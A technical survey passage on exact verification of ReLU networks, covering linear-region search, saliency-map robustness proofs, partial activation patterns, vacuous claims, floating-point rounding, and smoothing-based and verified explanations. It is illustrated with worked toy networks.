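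Most of a region's inequalities are redundant, meaning that removing them would not change the polytope. The others form its walls, and another region lies on the far side of each wall. To find the walls, Xu and colleagues reverse one neuron's inequality at a time and use a linear program to test whether any input satisfies the new list. If one does, they add the new pattern to a queue. They prove that this search reaches every region inside a convex set of permitted inputs.

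The inequalities of later layers depend on the gates of earlier ones, so Xu and colleagues search deep networks layer by layer. They go through the regions of the first layer, then the pieces that the second layer cuts each region into, and so on. At each layer, they first discard the neurons that can't switch anywhere in the current piece.

Switching only the neuron that forms the wall can fail. Suppose the example network has an additional second-layer neuron whose weighted input is $h_1$. Where $x_1 \le x_2$, this input is 0 and the neuron is inactive. Crossing the line $x_1 = x_2$ activates both the first neuron and the new one. A search that switches only the first would look for inputs with $x_1 - x_2 > 0$ and $h_1 \le 0$, find none, and miss the region beyond the wall.

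Vincent and Schwager (2020) report in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* that this problem is common in practice. They solve it by going through the layers in order and working out the new state of every neuron whose weighted input is 0 on the shared wall. All other neurons keep their states, because their weighted inputs change continuously and can't switch sign there.

Other programs build the list of regions from the first layer down. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) cuts each region of the first $k$ layers along the boundaries of the next layer's neurons, then checks the property with a linear program in each final region. As Xu and colleagues point out, checking can't begin until the list is complete. A search that moves between neighbouring regions can instead stop at the first violation.

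This makes a large difference when a violation exists. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, Vincent and Schwager found unsafe inputs many times faster than the fastest existing exact method, but took about twice as long as that method to prove that there were none. Xu and colleagues tested three safety properties on 45 of these networks. For two of the properties, the first region they visited contained a violation whenever the network had one. For the third, they found most of the violations within the first 10,000 regions.

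They also tested an MNIST classifier with 60 hidden neurons on 50 images. When each pixel could change by 0.01, the label could change for 11 of the images. With changes of up to 0.05, many violations lay in the same region as the original image, but sometimes the search went through more than 10,000 regions before it found one.

A proof requires visiting every region that contains permitted inputs. An SMT solver can use one conflict to rule out a whole group of activation patterns. A plain region search can't do this, but it is easy to run in parallel. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) treats the pieces inside each first-layer region as a separate job, and reports that its program lists regions over 150 times faster than competing tools.

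Their application also involves a gradient condition. To prove that a physical system settles at a resting point, they train a ReLU network $V$ to behave like an energy. It should be zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and never increase as the system moves. If $f(x)$ is the system's direction of motion at $x$, the last requirement is $\nabla V \cdot f(x) \le 0$. Within one region $\nabla V$ is constant, so only $f$ varies. In their example, a network with two inputs and eight neurons has 16 regions, and the program finds violations in ten of them.

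### Attention robustness

Munakata and colleagues applied region search to saliency maps. They asked how far an image can change before its saliency map stops behaving as expected. They use "attention" to mean the saliency map, not the attention layers of a transformer.

They consider three kinds of change, each controlled by one number:

- **Brightness:** the same amount is added to every pixel.
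- **Patch:** an amount is added to the pixels in a fixed rectangle.
- **Translation:** each pixel's value moves linearly towards that of its neighbour.

Two ReLUs per pixel then keep the values between 0 and 1. The changes therefore form a small ReLU network, with 1,568 neurons for a 784-pixel image. Munakata and colleagues attach this network to the front of the classifier, and the combined network takes the amounts of change as its input. They combine two kinds of change at a time, so the search has two dimensions instead of 784.

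Let $\theta$ be the list of amounts, $x(\theta)$ the changed image and $M_j(\theta)$ the saliency map one would expect for class $j$. Under a change of brightness, the expected map is the original one. Under a translation, it is the original map shifted along with the image. The attention inconsistency adds up the distances between the actual and expected maps for all classes:

$$I(\theta) = \sum_j \operatorname{dist}\big(G_j(x(\theta)),\, M_j(\theta)\big)$$

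A range of changes has attention robustness if $I(\theta) \le \varepsilon$ for every $\theta$ in it.

#### When the map should stay still

In the two-neuron network, brightening both pixels of the image (0.6, 0.2) by $\beta$, where $\beta$ ranges from 0 to 0.4, leaves the first neuron's weighted input at 0.4. The second neuron's weighted input is $2\beta - 0.2$, so that neuron becomes active when $\beta$ passes 0.1. This gives two linear regions, and one sample from each is enough because both the actual and the expected saliency maps are constant within a region.

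At $\beta = 0.05$ the map of logit A is still (2, −2) and the inconsistency is 0. At $\beta = 0.3$ the map is (3, −1), and its L2 distance from the original is about 1.41. Logit B is constant, so it adds nothing. With $\varepsilon = 1$, attention robustness holds up to $\beta = 0.1$ and fails beyond it. Logit A never falls below 0.8, so the label is A throughout.

#### When the map should move

Shifting the same image right by a fraction $\theta$ of a pixel, with black filling the gap, gives the image $(0.6 - 0.6\theta,\; 0.2 + 0.4\theta)$ and the expected map $(2 - 2\theta,\; -2 + 4\theta)$. The activation pattern doesn't change until $\theta$ reaches 0.4, so the actual map stays at (2, −2) until then. The inconsistency is about $4.47\theta$, which exceeds 1 from $\theta \approx 0.22$ on, in the middle of the region, so checking only one sample from the region could miss it.

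Because the expected map is linear in $\theta$ within a region, its distance from the fixed actual map is convex in $\theta$. A convex function on a polytope reaches its largest value at a corner, so computing the distance at each corner shows whether the whole region is robust. The smallest value can lie anywhere in the region, so Munakata and colleagues use a convex optimiser to prove that the inconsistency is above $\varepsilon$ throughout.

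### Searching along the boundary

Even in two dimensions, visiting every region takes too long for larger networks, so Munakata and colleagues look instead for the outermost boundary, the place farthest from the original image where robustness ends. Their search starts at the original image and moves outward along a line. When it reaches a region where the inconsistency is at or near $\varepsilon$, it starts following the boundary from one neighbouring region to the next.

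The search might have run into an enclave, a small failing region surrounded by robust ones. If following the boundary leads back to the line at a point farther out, the search continues outward from there.

The search is certain to find the outermost boundary only if that boundary separates the unchanged image from the opposite corner of the parameter range. Otherwise, it can miss parts of the boundary. Regions inside the boundary that the search never visits may also contain non-robust enclaves, so the result maps where robustness ends but doesn't prove that everything inside is robust.

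Control engineers use a similar search to check barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function $b$ that is at least 0 in a safe set of states, and the system can't leave this set if $\nabla b \cdot f(x) \ge 0$ at its edge, where $b = 0$. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses interval bounds to find one linear region on this edge, then spreads from neighbour to neighbour, checking the condition only in regions that the edge crosses or runs along. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) starts by dividing the states into small boxes and using bounds to discard those that the edge can't cross.

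The boundary of a safe set is easier to follow than the boundary of attention robustness. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so $b$ must equal 0 somewhere between positive and negative values, and *SEEV* (2024) uses a linear program to test whether a region contains such a point. Attention inconsistency, however, can jump from 0 to 1.41 between neighbouring regions without equalling 1 in either. Munakata and colleagues therefore treat every region within a margin of $\varepsilon$ as part of the boundary, and a wider margin means more regions to visit.

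Their published pseudocode also switches one neuron at a time. Many pixels in a digit image have the same value, so a change in brightness pushes them all past 0 or 1 at once and their ReLUs switch together. Vincent and Schwager warn about this situation. The pseudocode has no step for it, although the tool may handle it elsewhere.

### How large the networks can be

Munakata and colleagues trained networks of six sizes on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. The four smaller sizes were fully connected, with 100 to 800 neurons in 2 to 16 layers. The two larger ones were convolutional, with 2,028 and 14,824 neurons. They used ten images from each dataset and three pairs of changes, which gives 60 runs per size. Each run had a limit of two hours and 30 GiB of memory. They measured inconsistency as the L2 distance, with $\varepsilon = 3$ and a margin of 0.2.

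The table compares a search for the boundary where the label changes with one for the boundary of attention robustness.

| Neurons | Label search timed out | Saliency search timed out | Saliency search ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 200 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| 400 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| 800 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| 2,028 | 0 | 33 | 8 |
| 14,824 | 0 | 0 | 56 |

The label search finished every run up to 2,028 neurons, while the saliency search timed out on some images with only 100 neurons. On the largest networks, both searches ran out of memory in 56 of the 60 runs. Following the boundary did save work compared with searching every region, which timed out in 25 runs at 100 neurons and 34 at 200 when checking labels and saliency together.

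Part of the gap between labels and saliency comes from the margin settings. The label search used no margin, and Munakata and colleagues found that the margin of 0.2 made the saliency search explore its boundary more widely than necessary. Running time rose with the number of walls the program tested, so a narrower margin should reduce it.

It wouldn't change the overall trend, though. The median time grew exponentially with the number of neurons for every version of the search, including the one for labels. Munakata and colleagues did not test VGG16, a standard image classifier, because they concluded that the search would be infeasible. They suggest combining the search with approximate methods where regions are dense.

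The number of images that counted as robust is harder to interpret. Every region the saliency search found was robust in 14 of 60 runs at 100 neurons, and in 30 at 400 neurons. But the threshold was 3 for every network, and gradient size differs between networks, so the larger networks may just have smaller gradients. Munakata and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear rule for choosing the threshold or the margin.

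### A faulty proof of a true statement

The method samples one changed image per region and uses its gradient for the whole region. This relies on the paper's Lemma 1, which states that the classifier's gradient with respect to the pixels is constant within each region of the combined network. The lemma is true, but the paper's argument for it is wrong.

The argument starts from two correct facts. Within a region of the combined network, the derivative of a logit with respect to an amount of change is constant, and so is the derivative of each pixel. It then divides one by the other:

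$$\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial S_j / \partial \theta}{\partial x_i / \partial \theta}$$

This would be valid if the image had only one pixel. With several pixels, the chain rule adds up their contributions:

$$\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial \theta}$$

One sum can't determine 784 separate derivatives. In the brightness example, logit A is $2(x_1 - x_2)$ for $\beta$ below 0.1, so it doesn't change when both pixels brighten equally. Its derivative with respect to $\beta$ is 0, and each pixel's derivative with respect to $\beta$ is 1. Dividing the first by the second gives a saliency map of (0, 0), but the true map is (2, −2). For a pixel that has already reached 0 or 1, the division is undefined because the pixel no longer changes, so its derivative is 0.

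A sound proof does not require division. The combined network contains all the classifier's ReLUs, so its activation pattern includes the classifier's. Two amounts of change in the same region of the combined network therefore produce images that activate the same neurons in the classifier. Each classifier pattern has exactly one gradient, so both images have the same saliency map.

The paper's appendix gives a small example of this reasoning, in which darkening a three-pixel image by 0.6 produces the combined pattern (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The first three entries belong to the pixels and the last two to the classifier. The error doesn't affect the method either, since Munakata and colleagues compute the gradient from the classifier's weights and its pattern at the sampled image.

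The converse of the lemma is false. When one more pixel reaches 0 or 1, the combined pattern changes, but the classifier's pattern may stay the same. In the smallest networks tested, 1,568 of the 1,668 ReLUs belong to the layers that change the image, so the search may visit many neighbouring regions with identical saliency maps.

### Fixing only some of the neurons

A single region is usually too small to be of interest, because two images of the same digit share much of their activation pattern but rarely all of it. Geng, Le and colleagues (*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, 2022) fix only the neurons whose activation state is the same for nearly all training images of a class, and leave the others free.

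To find this partial pattern for a digit, they run its training images through the network and count how often each neuron is active. With a threshold of 99%, a neuron must be active if it was active for at least 99% of the images, and inactive if it was active for at most 1%. A lower threshold fixes more neurons, so fewer images follow the pattern.

| Threshold | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern for 1 | Range across all ten digits | Other digits that follow the pattern for 1 |
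|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 of 1,135 (99%) | 96–99% | 8 images |
| 99% | 959 (84%) | 71–84% | 0 |
| 95% | 456 (40%) | 20–40% | 0 |
| 90% | 126 (11%) | 3–14% | 0 |

A partial pattern speeds up verification because a fixed neuron, like a stable one, needs no case split. The solver only has to add the condition $z \ge 0$ or $z \le 0$.

Marabou proved that every input that follows the 99% pattern for the digit 1 gets the label 1. The network was one of two fully connected MNIST classifiers from the 2021 verification competition, with 256 neurons per layer. The proof applies across the entire input space and covers the 84% of test images of a 1 that follow the pattern. By contrast, when each pixel of a single image of a 1 could change by 0.2, Marabou found three kinds of misclassified images.

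Geng and colleagues also used Marabou to prove that no input can follow the 99% patterns of two different digits. With the 100% patterns, they could construct an input that follows both digits' patterns for any pair of digits.

They also combined the patterns with the usual neighbourhood of an image, testing seven MNIST images for which the competition's tools had found misclassified neighbours. When they considered only neighbours that follow the 99% pattern of the image's class, they could prove the label for all seven images with pixel changes of up to 0.05, and for six with changes of up to 0.3.

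The results were weaker for a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs that classifies CIFAR10 photographs. No useful pattern existed at the 100% threshold. With pixel changes of up to 0.12, ten times the competition's limit, Marabou verified none of seven images at the 99% threshold and three at 90%. Each of these checks also ruled out only one of the nine wrong labels.

These proofs don't make the networks more robust. The misclassified neighbours still exist, but they don't follow the pattern, so the claim no longer covers them. A lower threshold makes a proof easier partly by excluding more inputs. On MNIST, the 90% patterns exclude at least 86% of each digit's test images.

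#### Why the gradient can still vary

A partial pattern doesn't determine the saliency map, because each free neuron can be either active or inactive. Geng and colleagues illustrate their method with a six-neuron network trained on 20 points in the plane. The pattern for one class fixes five neurons and leaves one free. That neuron is inactive for eight of the class's ten training points and active for the other two, so the class can have two different gradients.

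In the two-neuron example network, suppose the first neuron must be active and the second is free. The gradient of logit A is then

$$G_A = (2 + \delta_2,\; -2 + \delta_2),$$

which is either (2, −2) or (3, −1). The claim $|g_1| > |g_2|$ holds for one of these maps and not for the other. The signs are the same in both, however, so the partial pattern is enough to prove that raising $x_1$ raises the logit and raising $x_2$ lowers it.

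With $m$ free neurons, there are at most $2^m$ gradients. If a partial pattern leaves 20 neurons free, a region search visits at most about a million regions, regardless of the network's size. Adding the pattern to a saliency-robustness query would remove the fixed neurons' case splits from both the forward and backward passes.

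## What a proof about saliency establishes

A saliency-robustness proof links a condition on the vanilla gradient to a label, for one network. It does not establish whether the highlighted pixels caused the network to assign that label, or whether they are a sensible reason for it, which is what people who look at saliency maps usually want to know. The proven statement can also be vacuously true, or fail to hold on the computer that runs the network.

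### Trivially true properties

A claim of the form "if P then Q" is true whenever P is never true. In the two-neuron example network, $g_1$ is never above 3. A solver will therefore prove both that every input with $g_1 \ge 4$ gets class A and that every such input gets class B. Both proofs are correct, but neither applies to any actual input.

A proof about saliency can hold merely because no permitted input has the required saliency map, and this could easily happen with images. An engineer might draw the map that a good digit classifier ought to have and require all 784 derivatives to be close to the drawing. The network has only finitely many maps, and quite possibly none of them is close enough. The engineer can check by running the query without its condition on the label. If the result is "unsat", no permitted input has such a map.

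A claim can also be empty because every permitted input gets the label anyway. This is true of the restricted claim from the worked example, that $|g_1| > |g_2|$ implies class A when $x_1 \ge 0.9$. Logit A is above 0.5 everywhere in that strip, so the saliency condition has no effect. If the query is still unsatisfiable with the saliency condition dropped and the negated label kept, the claim is empty in this way.

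SMT-LIB's `push` and `pop` commands add constraints temporarily, so one script can run all three queries. In the earlier script, these lines replace everything from `(assert (> a1 a2))` on:

```
(push 1)
(assert (> a1 a2))  ; does any input meet the condition?
(check-sat)
(assert (> B A))    ; does such an input get another label?
(check-sat)
(pop 1)
(push 1)
(assert (> B A))    ; does any input at all get another label?
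(check-sat)
(pop 1)
```

The table gives the answers for four claims about the example network.

| Claim | Some input meets the condition | Some permitted input gets another label | Counterexample exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert g_1\rvert > \lvert g_2\rvert$ implies A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with $x_1 \ge 0.9$ | Yes | No | No |
| $g_1 \ge 4$ implies A | No | Yes | No |
| $g = (0, 0)$ implies B | Yes | Yes | No |

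Only the last claim is both true and informative. A blank saliency map for logit A means both neurons are inactive, so logit A is 0 and the network predicts class B.

Finding one satisfying input is still a weak test, because the solver may return an image that looks like static. It also helps to count how many test images meet the condition, as Geng and colleagues did for their activation patterns.

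### Biases and saturated inputs

The gradient formula contains weights and gates but no biases. A hidden neuron's bias can still affect the saliency map by switching a gate, but a bias added to a logit can't. In the example network, logit B consists only of a bias, 0.5. Changing it to −0.1 leaves every saliency map unchanged, but because logit A is never negative, the network now predicts class A for every input. This makes the refuted claim that $|g_1| > |g_2|$ implies class A true, and the claim that a blank map implies class B false.

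The solver handles both versions correctly because the forward constraints include the biases. A person who sees only the maps can't tell the two networks apart. Any change to the biases therefore requires repeating the proof, even if every map stays the same.

Linear classifiers are the extreme case because their gradient is the same for every input. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the gradient with the function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose map is always $(w_1, w_2)$. A saliency condition therefore holds for all inputs or for none, so any true saliency-robustness claim about a linear classifier is trivially true.

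The gradient also misses inputs that have already had their full effect. Imagine a classifier for photographs of horses with two inputs between 0 and 1, the brightness $w$ of a watermark and the strength $a$ of the animal's outline:

$$S_{\text{horse}} = 5 - 10\max(0,\, 0.5 - w) + a, \qquad S_{\text{other}} = 3$$

Once $w$ reaches 0.5, the neuron is inactive and the derivative of the horse logit is 0 with respect to the watermark and 1 with respect to the animal. The claim that every input whose map highlights only the animal gets the label "horse" is true, because the horse logit is at least 5 for these inputs. The claim also passes the checks for triviality, because the input $w = 0.8$, $a = 0.4$ has such a map and the input $w = 0$, $a = 0.4$ gets the other label.

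At $w = 0.8$, however, no change to the animal can alter the label, but removing the watermark always does. The network therefore recognises horses by the watermark, and an engineer would be wrong to take the proof as evidence that it recognises them by the animal.

Watermarks like this have occurred in real data. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) mentions that about 20% of the horse training images in PASCAL VOC, a standard photo collection, had one. It also warns that explanations may not reveal such a shortcut in every instance, even when the model uses it consistently. Saturation can cause this.

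### Rounding

The solver uses exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds after nearly every operation. Suppose the two-neuron network receives the input $x_1 = 0.75$, $x_2 = 0.25 + 2^{-25}$. The second neuron's weighted input, $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, is exactly $2^{-25}$, so both neurons are active and the map is (3, −1). In 32-bit arithmetic, $x_1 + x_2$ rounds to 1, so the weighted input becomes 0 and the map is (2, −2). A proof about inputs with the map (2, −2) would not cover this input, even though a user would see that map.

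If the software subtracts 1 from $x_1$ before adding $x_2$, nothing gets rounded and the map is (3, −1) again. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a protocol for checking neural network computations across different hardware, lists several causes of such variation in real systems, including sums whose result depends on the order of the terms and differences in how a processor schedules its work. The same image can therefore have different maps on two machines.

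*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measures how much rounding matters for proofs about labels. The proofs came from a certifier that checks whether the predicted label's logit exceeds every other logit by more than $L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted distance from the image and $L$ limits how fast this margin can shrink as the image changes. The certifier is formally verified and computes in exact arithmetic, but it assumes that the network does too.

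For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the distances used in practice, the search found no certified test image with a differently labelled neighbour. This result depends on the rounding errors being small, but the certifier never checks that they are.

To show the danger, Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and gave the logits biases that compensate for it. In exact arithmetic, the additions nearly cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, they leave rounding errors that are very large relative to the real signal. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the permitted distance that got a different label. The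 same change produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, and there may be more because the search was incomplete. An SMT formula for such a network would include the biases but treat the arithmetic as exact, so it would miss the rounding errors.

Murray calculates how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the neighbourhood and requires a correspondingly larger lead. The new check rejected every certificate that the search had refuted. On MNIST, the certified share of test images fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, though comparing the network with a 64-bit run of itself raised it to 32.95%.

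A rounding error of $2^{-25}$ can change a derivative by a whole unit, so a larger lead isn't enough for a saliency claim. One could instead calculate a bound $\tau$ on the rounding error in each neuron's weighted input $z$, and allow either gate value in the backward pass whenever $z$ lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If small margins on the logits and derivatives covered the remaining errors, an "unsat" result would then hold for the deployed network too. This requires a second Boolean variable for each neuron whose $z$ can come this close to zero.

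### Whether gradient maps reflect the model

Linking a map to a label is of little use for understanding the network if the map doesn't reflect how the network works. The vanilla gradient passed both of Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests. In the first, they replaced trained weights with random ones. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The vanilla gradient maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit, so its map looks plausible even though the network had only memorised random labels.

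These tests can rule out a map that ignores the network, but they can't show that the largest derivatives mark the features the network relies on. For example, the gradient of the horse classifier depends on the classifier's weights but would still mislead people about the watermark.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features* tests that stronger assumption on four image benchmarks and on a variant of MNIST built so that the discriminative features are known. The gradients of ordinarily trained networks could violate the assumption badly, while those of networks trained to resist perturbed inputs satisfied it reasonably well. So the usefulness of a proof about a gradient map depends partly on how the network was trained.

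In the experiments of Bhusal and colleagues, such training reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.9% to 80.5%. They also asked 65 people to judge saliency maps, and the participants found the maps more trustworthy when the network was trained this way and also had an internal smoothing step. These ratings measure how convincing the maps are, not whether they are correct.

In *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) are more pessimistic about saliency maps in general. They conclude from a series of experiments that the maps carry too little information to explain a network's accuracy, the relationship between classes or the effect of modifying an image. They also consider the usual evaluation metrics unfair, because each has its own hidden assumptions.

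Their point about classes applies to the saliency-robustness query, which constrains one logit's gradient even though the label depends on all the logits. Using the gradient of the difference between two logits would help somewhat, since it measures how the input affects one class's score relative to the other's, but it would still leave out the biases and the saturated inputs.

### Comparing explanation methods by proof

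Le and colleagues address the problem of evaluation by replacing human judgement with a solver. Le calls this "a robust way to compare different explanation methods".

A formal proof removes one source of disagreement about saliency. Two engineers who disagree about whether a heatmap looks like a 7 can still agree on a formal condition, and they will then get the same answer from any sound solver. If the answer is a counterexample, both can run it through the network to check it.

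The test measures how well a map predicts the label, which a map can do without explaining anything. For example, a method could return the input image itself as the saliency map. Requiring the map to be close to a given picture then means requiring the input to be close to that picture, so the claim becomes ordinary robustness, which verifiers often prove. In the two-neuron network, this method does better on the test than the vanilla gradient. Every input within 0.1 of (0.9, 0.5) in each coordinate gets class A, whereas inputs with the vanilla gradient (3, −1) can get either class.

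One worry in Le's thesis is that an explanation may make sense only because it visualises the input and ignores the model. The formal comparison could favour such an explanation. Running the tests of Adebayo and colleagues first would be a sensible safeguard, since an explanation that only copies the image doesn't change when the weights do.

Solver performance also affects the ranking of saliency methods. Integrated gradients will probably time out more often than the vanilla gradient because its formula is much larger, regardless of how well it explains the network. A fair comparison also requires equally strict conditions for each method, and it isn't obvious how to match a tolerance on derivatives with a tolerance on maps that have different units.

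Finally, a claim may fail because of the network rather than the explanation method. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, make this criticism of experiments that perturb an image and measure how much its map changes. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies when random noise of up to 0.05 was added to each pixel, and 85% when the noise was up to 0.06. They propose comparing maps only between nearby inputs that also have similar logits for the predicted class, so that a network's sensitivity to noise doesn't count against the explanation method.

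Saliency-robustness has a similar problem. The claim about $|g_1| > |g_2|$ fails when logit B is 0.5 and holds when it is −0.1, although the explanation method and all its maps are the same. A comparison of methods therefore applies only to the network tested, and a general ranking would need many networks. The vanilla gradient's success on MNIST is evidence that its maps can predict labels there, which is weaker than evidence that they explain the network's outputs.

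### Certificates from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee about the stability of a map and works on much larger networks. Levine and colleagues used it to guarantee a minimum overlap between the most salient pixels of two maps, which gives one number per image. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues certify individual pixels:

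1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.15$ to the image, 100 times over.
2. Compute a saliency map for each noisy copy and mark each pixel as important if it ranks in the top $K$%, and as unimportant otherwise.
3. Test statistically, for each pixel, whether one of the two marks has a probability above $\tau = 0.75$.
4. Certify that mark if so, and abstain otherwise.

A certified mark stays the same for every image within L2 distance $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) \approx 0.10$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The confidence level is 99.9%, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong because of misleading samples, whereas a solver's "unsat" has no sampling error.

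Anani and colleagues ran the method on five ImageNet classifiers, including a 152-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, with images of 224 × 224 pixels. No method in the previous sections computes exact gradient guarantees near this scale. Sampling still takes a lot of computation, and they used only 100 images.

The permitted change is small. A colour image of this size has 150,528 values. If they range from 0 to 1 and all change by the same amount, each can move by about 0.00026, roughly a fifteenth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. If only one value changes, it can move by up to 0.10.

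The certificate also applies to the smoothed map of marks, not to the raw map that a user normally sees. This distinction matters a great deal for the vanilla gradient. When Anani and colleagues computed it at the input pixels of ResNet-18, they could certify almost none of its marks. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes, had the highest share of certified pixels.

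Stability alone doesn't make a map informative. When the gradient was computed at the network's final spatial layer, a large share of pixels passed certification because the maps had almost the same grid-like pattern for every image. A test of whether maps highlight the right object put images of four different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and measured how many of the certified important pixels fell in the correct image. The final-layer gradient did no better than chance on this test.

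### Verified sufficient features

Another line of work uses network verifiers to find important input features without a gradient. It looks for a set of features that suffices for the label, meaning that the label stays the same if these features keep their values and all the others change by up to $\varepsilon$. Each check is an ordinary robustness query, so the formula only has to encode the forward pass.

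A simple algorithm goes through the features one at a time. For each feature, it uses a verifier to check whether the label can change when that feature varies together with all those already found irrelevant. If it can't, the feature is irrelevant and stays free. Otherwise, the feature becomes part of the explanation and keeps its value from then on.

Suppose the horse classifier receives the input $w = 0.8$, $a = 0.4$, and each freed feature can vary over its full range. Freeing the animal's outline never changes the label, so the outline is irrelevant. If the watermark is also freed, $w$ can be 0, which changes the label. The verified explanation is therefore the watermark, although the saliency map highlights only the animal. The solver can't determine whether a watermark is a good reason to call something a horse, but its result shows the engineer that this is the right question to ask.

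The answer depends on $\varepsilon$. If each feature may change by only 0.1, $w$ stays above 0.5 and the label is always "horse". The algorithm then finds both features irrelevant and returns an empty explanation.

Timeouts can also add irrelevant features to an explanation, because the usual algorithm includes a feature when the verifier runs out of time. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, report that optimal explanations, in which every feature is proved necessary, are hard to compute except on networks with only tens of nonlinear activations or few inputs. On an MNIST network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the explanation they could compute in the usual way covered a large part of the image.

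They therefore sort the features into three groups: irrelevant features, those for which the verifier found a change of label, and unknown features, for which it ran out of time. Unknown features can still vary in later queries. On the same MNIST image, the second group covered only a small area and suggested a recognisable change from one digit to another.

Leaving unknown features free can change the status of others. In a breast cancer classifier with nine inputs, the usual algorithm kept the seventh feature fixed after its check timed out, and found the eighth irrelevant. When De Palma and colleagues let the seventh vary too, the verifier found that the label could change, so the eighth became part of the explanation. Whether a feature belongs to the explanation depends on which others are free when it is tested, so the order of testing can affect the result.

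The guarantee is also weaker when there are unknown features, because the label is certain to stay the same only if those features keep their values along with the features in the explanation. Like a smoothing certificate but unlike a saliency-robustness proof, the guarantee covers only one image and the inputs near it.
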